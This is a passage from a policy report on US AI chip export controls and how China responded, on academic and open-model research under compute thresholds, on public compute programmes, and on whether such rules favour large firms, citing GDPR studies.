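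AMD, Nvidia's closest American competitor, is smaller and less able to absorb losses. In 2025 it took a charge of about $800 million on the MI308, a chip it had designed for China, equal to about a tenth of its research spending that year. But AMD's revenue rose from $25.8 billion in 2024 to $34.6 billion in 2025, and its research spending also rose.

### Designing chips to fit the rules

Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips to fit just within the American limits, only for the government to change the limits.

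| Chip | How it differed from the standard version | What stopped sales |
|---|---|---|
| A800 and H800 | Slower connections between chips | New limits in October 2023 |
| H20 | About 15% of the H100's calculating speed | A licence requirement in April 2025 |

The October 2022 rules restricted chips that had both high computing speed and fast connections to other chips. Nvidia then made the H800, which kept the H100's computing speed but cut its connection speed from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. A year later the government dropped the connection test and looked mainly at computing speed, so Nvidia made the much slower H20. The H20's large, fast memory still made it useful for running trained models.

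When the H20 needed a licence too, Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mainly for chips and components that it had made or ordered and could no longer sell in China. This was more than the $4.0 billion it spent on research that quarter. It recovered only $180 million the next quarter.

Nvidia doesn't publish the engineering cost of these redesigns, but it was probably much smaller than the write-down, because the H800 and H20 are reduced versions of an existing chip. If 200 engineers at $400,000 each had worked on the H20 for a year, they would have cost $80 million, or less than 2% of the charge. The redesigns may have slowed innovation more than those salaries suggest, because the engineers could have been working on better chips. Still, most of the damage came from building up stock for a market that a government could close with one decision.

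The January 2026 rule on the H200 reduces this particular waste, because it gives Nvidia little reason to design another chip only for China.

### Should chips report where they are?

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would bar companies from exporting advanced chips that lack a way to check their location. The aim is to detect chips smuggled to China, without sending inspectors to every data centre.

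In one version, a server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server measures how long the exchange takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the answer arrives within 5 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 500 kilometres of the server. A chip in Beijing, some 4,500 kilometres away, would need at least about 45 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. The chip's owner can delay the answer but can't make it arrive sooner. The method fails if someone extracts the key and answers from another machine.

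The cost depends on whether existing hardware can do this with new software. In an invented example, 50 engineers at $400,000 each would cost $20 million a year. That is less than 0.1% of Nvidia's research spending at the mid-2026 rate, but 20% of the budget of a start-up that spends $100 million a year on designing chips. The gap would be large with any realistic figures.

Losing customers' trust could cost Nvidia more. The company has opposed mandatory tracking and remote shutdown features, arguing that hackers could exploit them. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, and the company denied that its chips had back doors. Customers in other countries might also prefer a chip that doesn't report to a server chosen by the US government.

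If a location check could confirm that a chip was still in Johor, the US government would have less reason to make an honest Malaysian buyer wait for a licence. But location checks wouldn't detect remote access, because the result would be the same whether a Malaysian bank or a Chinese AI company was using the chip.

### How Chinese companies responded

The most careful evidence on Chinese research comes from a study of an older rule. In 2007 the United States restricted exports to China of civilian products that could have military uses. The draft rule covered 77 categories of products, but officials removed 18 after companies commented. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese companies that had imported the restricted products with companies that had imported only those removed from the draft.

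Imports of the restricted products from the United States fell by 89.5% and total imports of them fell by 55.4%, so other countries replaced only part of the American supply. The affected companies increased their research spending by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%. Their patents in unrelated technologies also rose by 41.6%, so they did more than copy what they could no longer buy. Chinese suppliers of the restricted products more than quadrupled their patent applications for those products.

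The two groups of companies weren't perfectly matched, because officials removed products partly for being less useful to the military or easy to buy elsewhere. A company can also patent an invention without having a working substitute. Chinese companies needed years to make some of these products, and an advanced AI chip is much harder to make than most of them.

Research on the Entity List gives a more mixed picture. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, found that a listing reduced a Chinese company's revenue by 58%, its workforce by 33% and its assets by 36%, but had no significant effect on its solvency. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, found no increase in research spending at blacklisted companies between 2015 and 2022, although those under the strictest licensing received more financial support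 from the Chinese government. Liu, Ruan and Zheng, however, found more innovation at blacklisted companies and at their Chinese suppliers and competitors, with state-owned firms leading among the suppliers and competitors.

These results may differ because the companies lost different things. A company that can't buy one American component has a good reason to develop a substitute and still has the revenue to pay for it. A blacklisted company has the same reason but may have much less money. Its Chinese suppliers are in the best position, because they gain a customer that can no longer buy from American companies. Their share prices rose by about 3.5% when the US announced a blacklisting, while those of American suppliers fell.

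### Scarce chips and efficient models

Chinese AI developers have said openly that they don't have enough chips. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. A year later, DeepSeek said in its technical report on V3.2 that the model had less world knowledge than the best closed models because it had been trained with less compute. In November 2025, Tencent blamed the supply of AI chips for its lower-than-planned spending on equipment.

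DeepSeek is also the usual example of innovation caused by the controls. Its V3 model, released in December 2024, matched much more expensive models on many tests. According to DeepSeek, the final training run took 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s, which would cost $5.6 million at $2 an hour. That figure leaves out salaries, earlier experiments and the price of the chips, so it isn't the full cost of developing the model. The final run used about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU's systemic-risk threshold and a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4.

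Some of the savings came from techniques that DeepSeek would have had good reason to use even without export controls. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and it does much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take less time and memory than 16-bit ones. American companies had already worked on both ideas, which also save money on unrestricted chips.

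One part of the work was a more direct response to American rules. Nvidia had slowed the connections between H800 chips to meet the 2022 limits, so the chips could spend a lot of time waiting for data from each other. DeepSeek's engineers wrote their own communication software and reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to run it. With H100s, they could probably have used more of those units for training. The controls therefore inspired some clever engineering, but part of it only made up for a handicap the controls had created.

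The gap between Chinese and American models is now quite small. AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in December 2026 that the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October, Epoch AI had estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

A gap of a few months doesn't prove that the controls failed. American companies have stronger models that they haven't released, and Chinese developers have been renting advanced chips abroad and, in some cases, using smuggled ones. Distillation from the best closed models can also help developers catch up with less compute. Benchmarks also don't measure how many customers a company can serve, and a developer with a tenth of the chips might match a competitor's model but still have to turn most users away.

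### Chinese chips and the machines that make them

China was trying to replace foreign chips long before the controls on AI chips. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* describes "indigenous innovation" as a long-standing Chinese policy, and the government was heavily subsidising chip production by the mid-2010s. Huawei's 28% share of China's market for AI accelerators in 2025 is therefore not all due to American policy. The Chinese government has also discouraged companies from buying some of the Nvidia chips that Washington allowed them to buy.

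The controls gave Chinese companies that had preferred American chips more reason to switch to domestic ones. Subsidies make domestic chips cheaper, but a lower price isn't enough to make a developer rewrite its software for a slower product. A developer has more reason to do so when it can't be sure of getting the next Nvidia chip. The United States has also increased the pressure quickly, adding an average of 10 Chinese companies a year to the Entity List from 2014 to 2018 and 264 in 2024.

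Chinese suppliers have quickly gained share in China's market for chip-making equipment. According to R Street, a free-market think tank, the Chinese-made share of the equipment used in China rose from 25% in 2024 to 35% in 2025, beating the government's target. The number of Chinese companies among the world's 20 largest equipment makers rose from one in 2022 to four by 2025. China may have beaten the target because the controls sped up the switch to domestic equipment, or because the target was easy.

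Much of the remaining equipment came from America's allies. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a working paper from the European Commission's research centre, examines monthly trade in 32 categories of goods from 2017 to August 2024. American controls reduced US chip exports to China by 21%. They had no significant effect on American exports of chip-making equipment, but other countries' exports of it to China rose by 66.2%, or about $11.45 billion a year. The increase was 139% for the European Union and 65% for Japan.

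Some Chinese companies may have been stocking up before the Netherlands and Japan introduced their own restrictions, so part of the increase may be temporary. But the machines last for years. Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) estimate in *The Lithography Loophole* that the several hundred older lithography machines in China could print millions of high-end dies, the pieces of silicon that carry a chip's circuits, for Huawei's AI chips in 2026. Actual production could be much lower if many dies are faulty or if Huawei can't get enough memory.

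### A brake or a stimulus?

Supporters of the controls think they mainly slow China down. In 2024 Gina Raimondo, then US Commerce Secretary, said that Chinese technology was years behind and that the controls were working. Critics think the controls spur on America's rivals. ITIF's *Backfire* (2025) argues that they helped Huawei and hurt American companies, and CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* says they are "inadvertently catalyzing" a more ambitious Chinese effort.

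Chip controls can both slow innovation and redirect it, because the two effects work at different speeds. A developer that can't buy chips has less computing power immediately, while a domestic chip industry takes many years to catch up. The policy therefore looks better to someone who thinks the next few years of AI development will be decisive than to someone who expects a long commercial competition. The econometric studies can't settle this, because most of their data end by 2024 and the 2007 rule didn't cover anything as valuable as AI chips.

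The two sides agree that the United States should coordinate controls with its allies. ITIF wants it to act with them or not at all, and Fedasiuk and Torres want the allies to restrict older lithography machines too. The trade figures support this position. When only the United States restricts a product, its companies can lose business to European and Japanese competitors while China keeps its access.

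If controls redirect research instead of stopping it, the world may also pay for the same work twice. Suppose an American and a Chinese company each spend $5 billion designing chips that do the same job. Customers might benefit from the competition, but much of the second $5 billion goes to solving problems that somebody has already solved. Developers then have to adapt their software to two kinds of chip. This duplication is a cost to the world economy even if neither company's research budget falls.

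China has begun to restrict exports of its own technology too. Wccftech's *China Is Rapidly Deploying Its Own Export Controls* summarises a report by the German research institute MERICS, which describes the country as changing from a "technology seeker to a technology provider". On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some models, agents and computing clusters. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain free to export.

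The draft exempts technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases, and offers simpler licences for future open-source exports. It also doesn't apply to foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website, an app or a programming interface. This resembles the American position before November 2026, when renting a chip over the internet didn't count as exporting it. But a Chinese developer would need a licence to install a restricted model on servers abroad. If those servers were in Malaysia and used Nvidia chips, the project could need permission from both the Chinese and American governments.

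## What happens to university and open-model research?

Most academic AI projects use far too little computing power to reach a training-compute threshold. Chip licences can still delay researchers in some countries, and academics almost everywhere would suffer if companies stopped releasing models that anyone can download. No one seems to have measured either effect. Universities had fallen far behind industry before any of these rules existed, and public computing programmes have closed little of the gap.

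### The gap without any rule

In *The De-democratization of AI* (2020), Ahmed and Wahed described a "compute divide" between firms and universities. They found that companies' share of deep-learning papers at ten leading conferences had grown, especially after 2012. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) reports that academics were turning to research that needs less compute or that starts from a model a company has trained and released.

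Universities now produce hardly any notable AI models. Allen and Taufer (2026) report in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* that industry produced nearly 90% of notable models in 2024 and that Epoch AI found none from academia. They also cite a 2024 survey in which a typical academic could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% had no budget for cloud computing.

*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also reports a median of four GPUs for published papers on foundation models, the large models that other people adapt to many tasks. The study covers papers from eight conferences between 2022 and 2024 and includes a survey of 229 first authors, whose projects took a median of 123 days.

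These two medians give a rough cost for a typical project. Four H100s running continuously for 123 days at $3 an hour each would cost about $35,000 and perform 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, a sixth of the EU's lower threshold. The true figure is probably lower, because GPUs stand idle while people write, and the most common chip in these papers was the A100, which is about a third as fast as the H100. But 46% of the authors whose answers could be compared with their papers had used more GPUs than they reported.

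Academic hardware has improved, but more slowly than the hardware behind the largest models. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) covers 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language processing. Among papers that gave enough detail, the median hardware could perform 91 trillion operations per second in 2020 and 1,248 trillion in 2025, about what four A100s can do. That 14-fold increase includes papers from industry, which tend to report more hardware. Allen and Taufer say the training compute of notable models doubles about every five months, which is roughly 4,000-fold growth in five years. Training compute depends on how long the hardware runs as well as its speed, but longer training runs could explain only a small part of the difference.

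More hardware doesn't seem to make a paper much more influential. In Chen and colleagues' data for 2020 to 2023, the fifth of papers with the most powerful hardware accounted for 84% to 90% of reported hardware capability but only 27% to 32% of citations. After they controlled for year, venue and topic, ten times as much hardware was associated with a rise of just 3.5 percentage points in a paper's citation ranking. But citations can be counted only for studies that were run, so the data don't measure how much knowledge is lost because academics can't afford ten thousand GPUs.

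Allen and Taufer compared 146 American universities with very high research activity. In states that qualify for a federal programme to build up research capacity, the median university spends $6.1 million a year on computing research, compared with $14.9 million in the other states. A fixed compliance cost would therefore take up more than twice as large a share of that spending at the median university in the qualifying states. Educators quoted in *Developing Strategies to Increase Capacity in AI Education* (2025) said that even universities with large computing centres mostly reserve them for research rather than teaching.

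### Do the legal duties reach universities?

A group with four H100s would need two years to reach 10²³ FLOP and about 200 years to reach 10²⁵. Large collaborations can reach 10²³ sooner. BLOOM, an open model that an international group of researchers trained on a French public supercomputer in 2022, took about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, above the EU's lower threshold of 10²³.

The AI Act exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A professor who trains a model only to study it therefore has no obligations under the Act, whatever the model's size. It is less clear whether the exemption still applies when a university publishes the model and companies start using it in products. If it doesn't, the open-source exemption could still remove most of the paperwork, leaving the copyright policy and the summary of training content. For a model like BLOOM, whose developers documented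 their data in detail, the extra work would probably be modest.

New York's original bill exempted all accredited colleges and universities doing academic research. The State Senate's amended text exempts only those in New York State and Empire AI, a consortium that provides computing power to the state's universities. A Massachusetts university that made a model available in New York would therefore not be exempt. In practice, this would matter only if the university could spend about $208 million on a training run above 10²⁶ operations.

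Academics benefit more from the definition of "deploying" a model, the act that triggers the duty to publish a report. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the engrossed version of SB 315, giving a third party access mainly so it can research, develop or evaluate the model doesn't count as deployment. A company can therefore let a university study an unreleased model without publishing the report first. New York's text has a similar exclusion for development and evaluation but doesn't mention research.

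The rules could also affect universities through their contracts. UIDP, an organisation for cooperation between universities and companies, expects a draft federal AI bill to change purchasing and research agreements, although the bill's main duties would apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. For example, a developer might ask a university to report safety problems or restrict who can use a model. Such terms could add a few pages to a contract, or prevent the project if the university can't accept them. UIDP doesn't estimate the cost of these effects.

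### Foreign students and collaborators

A foreign student using an American university's account would probably not have noticed the customer checks that the US government proposed for cloud providers in 2024, because the provider's customer would have been the university. The checks never took effect, so nobody could measure whether they discouraged anyone.

The remote-access rule of November 2026 depends on where a customer is headquartered, not on a student's nationality. A group with four H100s would use only half a percent of the 12,000,000 TPP limit. But if the limit covers all of a data centre's Chinese customers combined, as Morrison Foerster describes it, an operator close to the limit might turn away a small Chinese laboratory in favour of a customer that pays more. It is also unclear whether a Chinese university counts as a "company" under the rule.

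Compute rules may reduce researchers' privacy more than their access to chips. Under the January 2026 rule on H200 exports to China, BIS requires applicants to list remote users who are in China, Iran, Russia or five other places, or whose parent company has its headquarters there. A Chinese university that planned to rent those chips from a local cloud company could therefore appear on a list submitted to the US government. Some researchers might avoid the service for that reason, but no published count exists.

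The closest evidence comes from the China Initiative, a US campaign against economic espionage that began in 2018. *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the initiative made joint projects harder to administer and fund, and found that publication quality fell among Chinese researchers with earlier American collaborators. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) found signs of a "chilling effect" on ethnically Chinese scholars in the United States, though the effects on productivity were still small. Those researchers faced investigations and the risk of losing grants or visas. A form from a cloud provider is much less frightening, so customer checks alone should have a smaller effect.

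### Researchers in restricted countries

Export controls apply most directly to Chinese universities. In May 2024 the US added the University of Science and Technology of China and several institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences to its Entity List, according to a George Mason University notice, *Additional Restrictions Placed on Universities in China*. A national supercomputing centre in Guangzhou is also on the list. An American professor who sends them controlled equipment needs a licence, just as a company selling it does.

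The controls haven't cut Chinese universities off completely. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) uses Chinese government documents to trace purchases of restricted American-designed hardware by universities and research institutes in at least six cities between July 2025 and January 2026. Peking University's Health Science Centre, for example, awarded a contract for Nvidia networking equipment for medical AI. C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, treats these purchases as a security problem because some of the universities have ties to China's defence industry, but the records also show that ordinary medical research uses the restricted hardware. They don't show how many projects never started because of the controls, or how much more the successful buyers paid.

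The November 2026 rule requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to universities in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, even for a small order. The 200 hours of legal work assumed earlier would cost $31,400, almost as much as the $35,000 computing bill for a typical academic project. A three-month wait would take up about three-quarters of a 123-day project. A university could avoid both the legal cost and the wait by renting from an American cloud company, and a supplier could spread the legal work over many customers. It is too early to know how many orders are late.

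Elsewhere, money is often a bigger obstacle than licences. In *Bangladesh AI Readiness* (2026), an interview study, people at universities said they couldn't afford enough GPUs, so students learned the mathematics of AI without running large models. Removing export controls wouldn't help these universities much unless it also made chips considerably cheaper.

### If companies stopped releasing open models

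Anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. Researchers can run the model on their own machines, change it and examine its internal workings, which they can't do with a model that a company offers only as an online service. Hao and colleagues found that Meta's open-weight Llama models were the most widely used in foundation-model papers. Only 13% of the papers studied pre-training, the expensive first stage of building a model, while about 85% studied how to adapt a finished model or how it behaves in use.

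Replacing these models would be far beyond most academic budgets. Training a fairly small one, with 8 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens of text takes about 7 × 10²³ FLOP. At $3 an hour per H100, that costs $1.5 million, enough to fund more than 40 typical projects. Researchers would keep the models they had already downloaded, so the loss would be gradual, but after a few years they would be studying systems that few people still used.

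Compute rules could discourage companies from releasing their weights. Developers of open models lose the EU's exemption above 10²⁵ FLOP, and New York's law makes no exception for open weights at any size. A company that gives a model away also has less revenue to pay for compliance. Developers can't recall weights once people have copied them, so they may want to test an open model more thoroughly than one they can switch off. If a company expected an open release to be worth $500,000 in recruitment and goodwill, an extra $1 million of testing would be enough to make it keep the model closed.

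The strictest duties mostly apply to models that a typical academic group couldn't run. Llama 3.1-405B is above the EU's upper threshold, and its weights take up about 810 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Four H100s usually have 320 gigabytes of memory in total. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B is below the threshold and needs only about 145 gigabytes. A company could respond to the rules by keeping its largest model closed and still releasing smaller ones, perhaps distilled from it. Most academic work could then continue, although groups with access to large public clusters would lose the chance to study the biggest models.

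In 2024, Meta refused to license the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2, an open model, to users based in the EU. It blamed unpredictable regulation, but the main dispute was over privacy law and the use of Europeans' posts as training data. The case shows that a developer will withhold weights for legal reasons, but not that compute thresholds have this effect. No study appears to have separated the effect of thresholds from the commercial reasons for keeping a model closed.

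Export controls have not restricted published weights either. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences to export the weights of some very large closed models, but it exempted weights that anyone could download. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule removed this control on weights. Many of the best open models now come from China, so researchers elsewhere also depend on Beijing keeping the exemption for open-source releases in its own draft controls.

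### How much computing power do governments provide?

The United States started the pilot of its National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024. In its first two and a half years, the pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators, according to Allen and Taufer. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which runs it, says more than 25 private partners contribute. In September 2026 the NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a centre to coordinate the programme (Bruch 2026). The centre will mainly train users and connect them with other organisations' computers. If it spent all $7 million a year on renting H100s at $3 an hour, it could run only about 270 of them year-round. MeriTalk reports that senators have reintroduced a bill to establish the NAIRR in law.

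California's CalCompute doesn't exist yet. SB 53, the 2025 law behind it, calls for a publicly owned cloud platform, preferably within the University of California, and for a plan by 1 January 2027. A 14-member consortium has to write the plan, but the state can't appoint its members until the legislature provides money, according to the UC CalCompute Coalition. The coalition was still campaigning for that money in May 2026.

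Britain's AI Research Resource opened in July 2025 and gives researchers, small companies and public bodies free access to two supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge, according to the technology ministry's *Expression of Interest* (DSIT, 2026). The government will have spent over £350 million on the two by 2030 and has promised an extra £1 billion to expand the country's capacity twentyfold (*AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*). In an answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister Narayan put total public spending on computing at up to £2 billion by 2030, including a new supercomputer in Edinburgh.

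The European Union has 19 "AI factories", publicly funded supercomputing centres with support staff. EU Reporter says more than €2.6 billion has been committed to them and their smaller satellite sites. Much larger "gigafactories" are planned, with up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion of private investment. Bidding closed on 12 November 2026, and ERA Portal Austria (2026) expects decisions by early 2027.

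Even the planned sites are smaller than the largest commercial clusters. xAI's Colossus 2 has about 555,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, according to *Where Are They Now*, a newsletter article by Eye on China. Dawn's size comes from the University of Cambridge's *Access to Dawn*, and the gigafactory figure comes from deeptech.build's *The €37 Billion Race*.

| Computing resource | AI chips | Share of Colossus 2's chip count |
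|---|---|---|
| Typical academic project | 4 | 0.0007% |
| Dawn | 1,024 | 0.2% |
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | 1% |
| One planned EU gigafactory | about 100,000 | 18% |
| Colossus 2 | about 555,000 | 100% |

The chip count understates the gap for the two British machines, because their chips are of the H100's generation or slower and a Blackwell chip is more than twice as fast as an H100. If Britain multiplies the two machines' combined capacity by twenty, it will have roughly a tenth of what Colossus 2 has now. But a university group doesn't need to match xAI, and Isambard-AI could give 100 groups 54 chips each, more than 13 times what a typical group has.

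### Does public compute work, and who profits?

There seems to be no published evaluation of whether access to any of these programmes increased research output. The NAIRR's figures count teams and projects, but nobody knows what those teams would have done without it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described the lack of evidence on feasible solutions as a key gap and said such efforts were unlikely to narrow the research divide meaningfully. Programmes that rank applications could help fill this gap by comparing the research output of teams that narrowly won access with that of teams that narrowly missed out.

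Offering access to public computers may not be enough to reach the researchers who need it most. Between 2014 and 2023, about 71% of the users of America's national academic computers came from the universities that do the most research, and they used about three-quarters of the computing time. Applying takes staff and experience that smaller universities often don't have. Small grants of computing time with a short application form would help more than a few large awards.

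Public money can also end up with the companies that already dominate the market, as the AI Now Institute warned about the first plans for the NAIRR. A publicly owned cluster avoids paying rent to Amazon or Microsoft, but its chips often still come from Nvidia. Donated services can also benefit the donors, because students who learn on a company's products may go on to buy them at work. Government Executive (2026) names Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft among the NAIRR's partners.

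Governments can support competition by spreading the money among more chipmakers. Dawn uses Intel chips, and Britain chose AMD's for a £36 million upgrade that should make the Cambridge facility six times as powerful, according to WiredGov. Researchers may then have to spend time adapting software written for Nvidia's chips.

The EU's AI gigafactories give private companies a larger role, with industry leading the consortia that build them. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) explains that public bodies will buy computing time from the winning consortia. The think tank interface wants the sites to offer businesses more flexible access, because the existing AI factories may do little for innovation if few companies use them. That would help start-ups but could leave universities with less computing time.

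Most public programmes serve only residents of the countries that run them. Projects on Dawn must take place in the United Kingdom and aim to benefit it, and the gigafactories will serve users in the participating European countries. A researcher in São Paulo or Kuala Lumpur who is waiting for an American chip licence can't apply to either.

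## Do rules of this kind favour large firms?

A rule that covers firms of every size can help the large ones, because a fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of a small firm's budget and cautious customers prefer well-known suppliers. When the EU began enforcing its privacy law in 2018, websites dropped many small technology suppliers and mostly kept Google, though much of that change had faded about six months later. Rules with high training-compute thresholds exempt most small developers, so they probably protect the leading firms much less.

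### Protecting the leaders or taxing them?

In *The Vibrant AI Competitive Landscape*, his testimony to a House antitrust subcommittee, Neil Chilson (2025) calls overregulation the biggest threat to competition in AI. Chilson heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a non-profit that favours light regulation of new technologies. He draws on the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that established companies often use political influence to obtain rules that keep competitors out. Chilson adds that legal, administrative and technical costs fall hardest on small and new firms, and that conflicting state laws increase these costs.

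Capture and compliance costs are separate problems. Compliance costs can favour large firms even if nobody lobbied for the rule, and successful lobbying can produce a weak rule that burdens no one. Chilson measures neither problem and doesn't discuss compute thresholds. His main example is the more than 900 AI bills, on a wide range of subjects, that state legislators had introduced that year.

If duties fall only on the largest developers, however, they tend to put those firms at a disadvantage. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made this argument in October 2025, after the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Amodei replied that California's SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and that harming start-ups would make no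 sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers. Both men had interests to defend, Amodei as the head of an AI company and Sacks as a technology investor. Amodei's description of the law is mostly right, although a smaller company that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations still has some duties.

A market leader gains from a costly rule only if the rule protects more of its profit than it costs. As a rough illustration, suppose the leader earns $1.5 billion a year in profit, and a new competitor would take 2% of that, or $30 million. If the rule costs the leader $3 million a year, the leader gains only if the rule makes the competitor's arrival more than 10 percentage points less likely. Another $3 million probably wouldn't deter a company that can pay $208 million for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

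Paperwork at the EU's lower threshold could stop many more companies, but a start-up of that size takes almost no business from the leader. A fixed cost therefore most easily deters the companies that the leaders currently have least reason to fear. A few of them might grow into serious competitors, and nobody can tell in advance which.

The AI market may also become concentrated without any regulation. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, point out that as the cost of training a leading model rises, a market of a given size can support fewer developers. Growth in the market works against this, and they don't know which effect will be stronger. Users' reluctance to switch products also helps the leaders. So does AI that writes code, because the developer with the best model can use it to build the next one faster.

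Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, adds that large technology companies control much of the computing power, data, models and distribution that newcomers need. A few million dollars of compliance work is small next to these advantages. Because of them, concentration could rise after a law takes effect even if the law had little to do with it.

Korinek and Vipra think the transparency duties in the EU's AI Act may help newcomers understand the established models and compete with them, but that its documentation and risk-management duties may burden start-ups. They don't estimate the size of either effect.

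### What if developers needed approval?

The laws now in force mostly require developers to document, test and report. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a stricter system, modelled on how the US government certifies aircraft. A developer would need a regulator's authorisation before starting a training run above a large compute threshold. It would then agree a list of requirements with the regulator, show by experiment that the model met them, and wait for approval before releasing it.

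The proposal identifies three ways such a system could hurt small firms. Large companies might lobby the regulator, a small firm might be unable to afford the process, and established companies might get through it faster. The last could happen without favouritism, because a regulator that has already certified five of a company's models knows its methods and staff, and can reasonably ask for less evidence about the sixth.

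If training compute grows fourfold a year, a newcomer that waits three months longer than an established rival will face competing models trained with about 40% more compute. The delay could easily cost more than the legal fees. The newcomer may also run out of money if it has to pay for idle chips and engineers while it waits.

*Certified Safe* nevertheless calls the burden on small firms a "shallow challenge", because the system would cover only the largest projects and the government could subsidise new entrants. That assessment depends on the threshold staying high relative to what small firms can afford. The paper treats the choice of threshold as a deep, unsolved problem, and warns that training a model with the abilities expected at 10²⁶ FLOP, which cost over $150 million in 2024, might cost only $1 million by 2028.

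The $1 million figure overstates how many small firms a fixed threshold would catch. It assumes better algorithms as well as cheaper hardware, but better algorithms don't lower the cost of reaching a threshold set in FLOP. *Certified Safe* cites an estimate that computing power per dollar doubles about every two years. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP that costs $208 million today would cost about $52 million in four years, which is still a lot for a start-up.

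### What happened after the EU's privacy law

The best evidence on whether digital regulation favours large firms comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU began to enforce on 25 May 2018. It limits how companies collect, share and use personal data. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (*Privacy & market concentration*, 2022) studied the suppliers that websites use for advertising, hosting, visitor statistics and similar services. They repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018, through a connection that appeared to be in France, and recorded which suppliers each page contacted. The average site used 14.5 suppliers before the deadline and 12.4 a week after it. Three-quarters of the drop happened within a couple of days of the deadline.

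They measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of all suppliers' percentage market shares. Ten equal firms would score 1,000 and a monopoly would score 10,000. The index stays the same if every supplier loses the same proportion of its customers, so it rises only when the larger suppliers lose a smaller proportion than the rest.

| Change from before the GDPR | After one week | After 27 weeks |
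|---|---|---|
| All suppliers per site | Down 14.4% | Up 0.3% |
| Concentration, all suppliers | Up 17.3% | Up 0.6% |
| Advertising suppliers per site | Down 24.1% | Down 6.3% |
| Concentration, advertising | Up 25.3% | Up 6.3% |

Google and Facebook account for the increase. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, and then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9% of the time. The pattern was much the same whether or not sites asked visitors for consent, which suggests that the sites' owners made the choice, not their visitors. Owners might keep Google because its product is better, or because it seems less likely to get the site into legal trouble.

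The market as a whole was still far from a monopoly. The concentration index for all suppliers rose only from 146 to 171, and American competition authorities at the time considered a market highly concentrated if its index was above 2,500. The score is low partly because each site uses many suppliers. Google's advertising platform, for example, reached 78% of the sites but had a market share of 14.5%.

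The GDPR may still have had an effect after six months, even though the number of suppliers per site had returned to its old level. That number had been growing before the law and might otherwise have risen further. Johnson and colleagues had no comparison group of websites unaffected by the GDPR, so the later figures are harder to interpret than the first week's. Regulators also fined nobody in this industry until December 2020, and websites may have gone back to their old suppliers because they saw others do so without being punished. The change lasted longest in advertising, which regulators watched most closely, so a law with stricter enforcement might have had a more lasting effect.

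Sites with a small share of European visitors cut more suppliers than sites with a large share. Johnson and colleagues suspect this is because the fines depend on worldwide revenue, so a site with few European visitors risked a large fine over a small part of its business. The AI Act also sets fines as a share of worldwide turnover. A developer with few European customers could therefore withhold its model from Europe, which would leave fewer competitors there.

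### Did the law stop new products?

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store each quarter from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps per quarter fell by 47%. Using an economic model of the app market, they estimate that the fall in new apps would eventually reduce the benefit to consumers by 32%.

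Their explanation is that nobody can predict which apps will succeed. Suppose each of 1,000 planned apps costs $10,000 to build and has a 1% chance of earning $1.2 million. Each has an expected revenue of $12,000, so it is worth building. If compliance adds $3,000 to the cost of each app, none is worth building, and the public loses about ten successful apps along with 990 failures. Consistent with this explanation, the number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell almost as much as the number of new apps overall.

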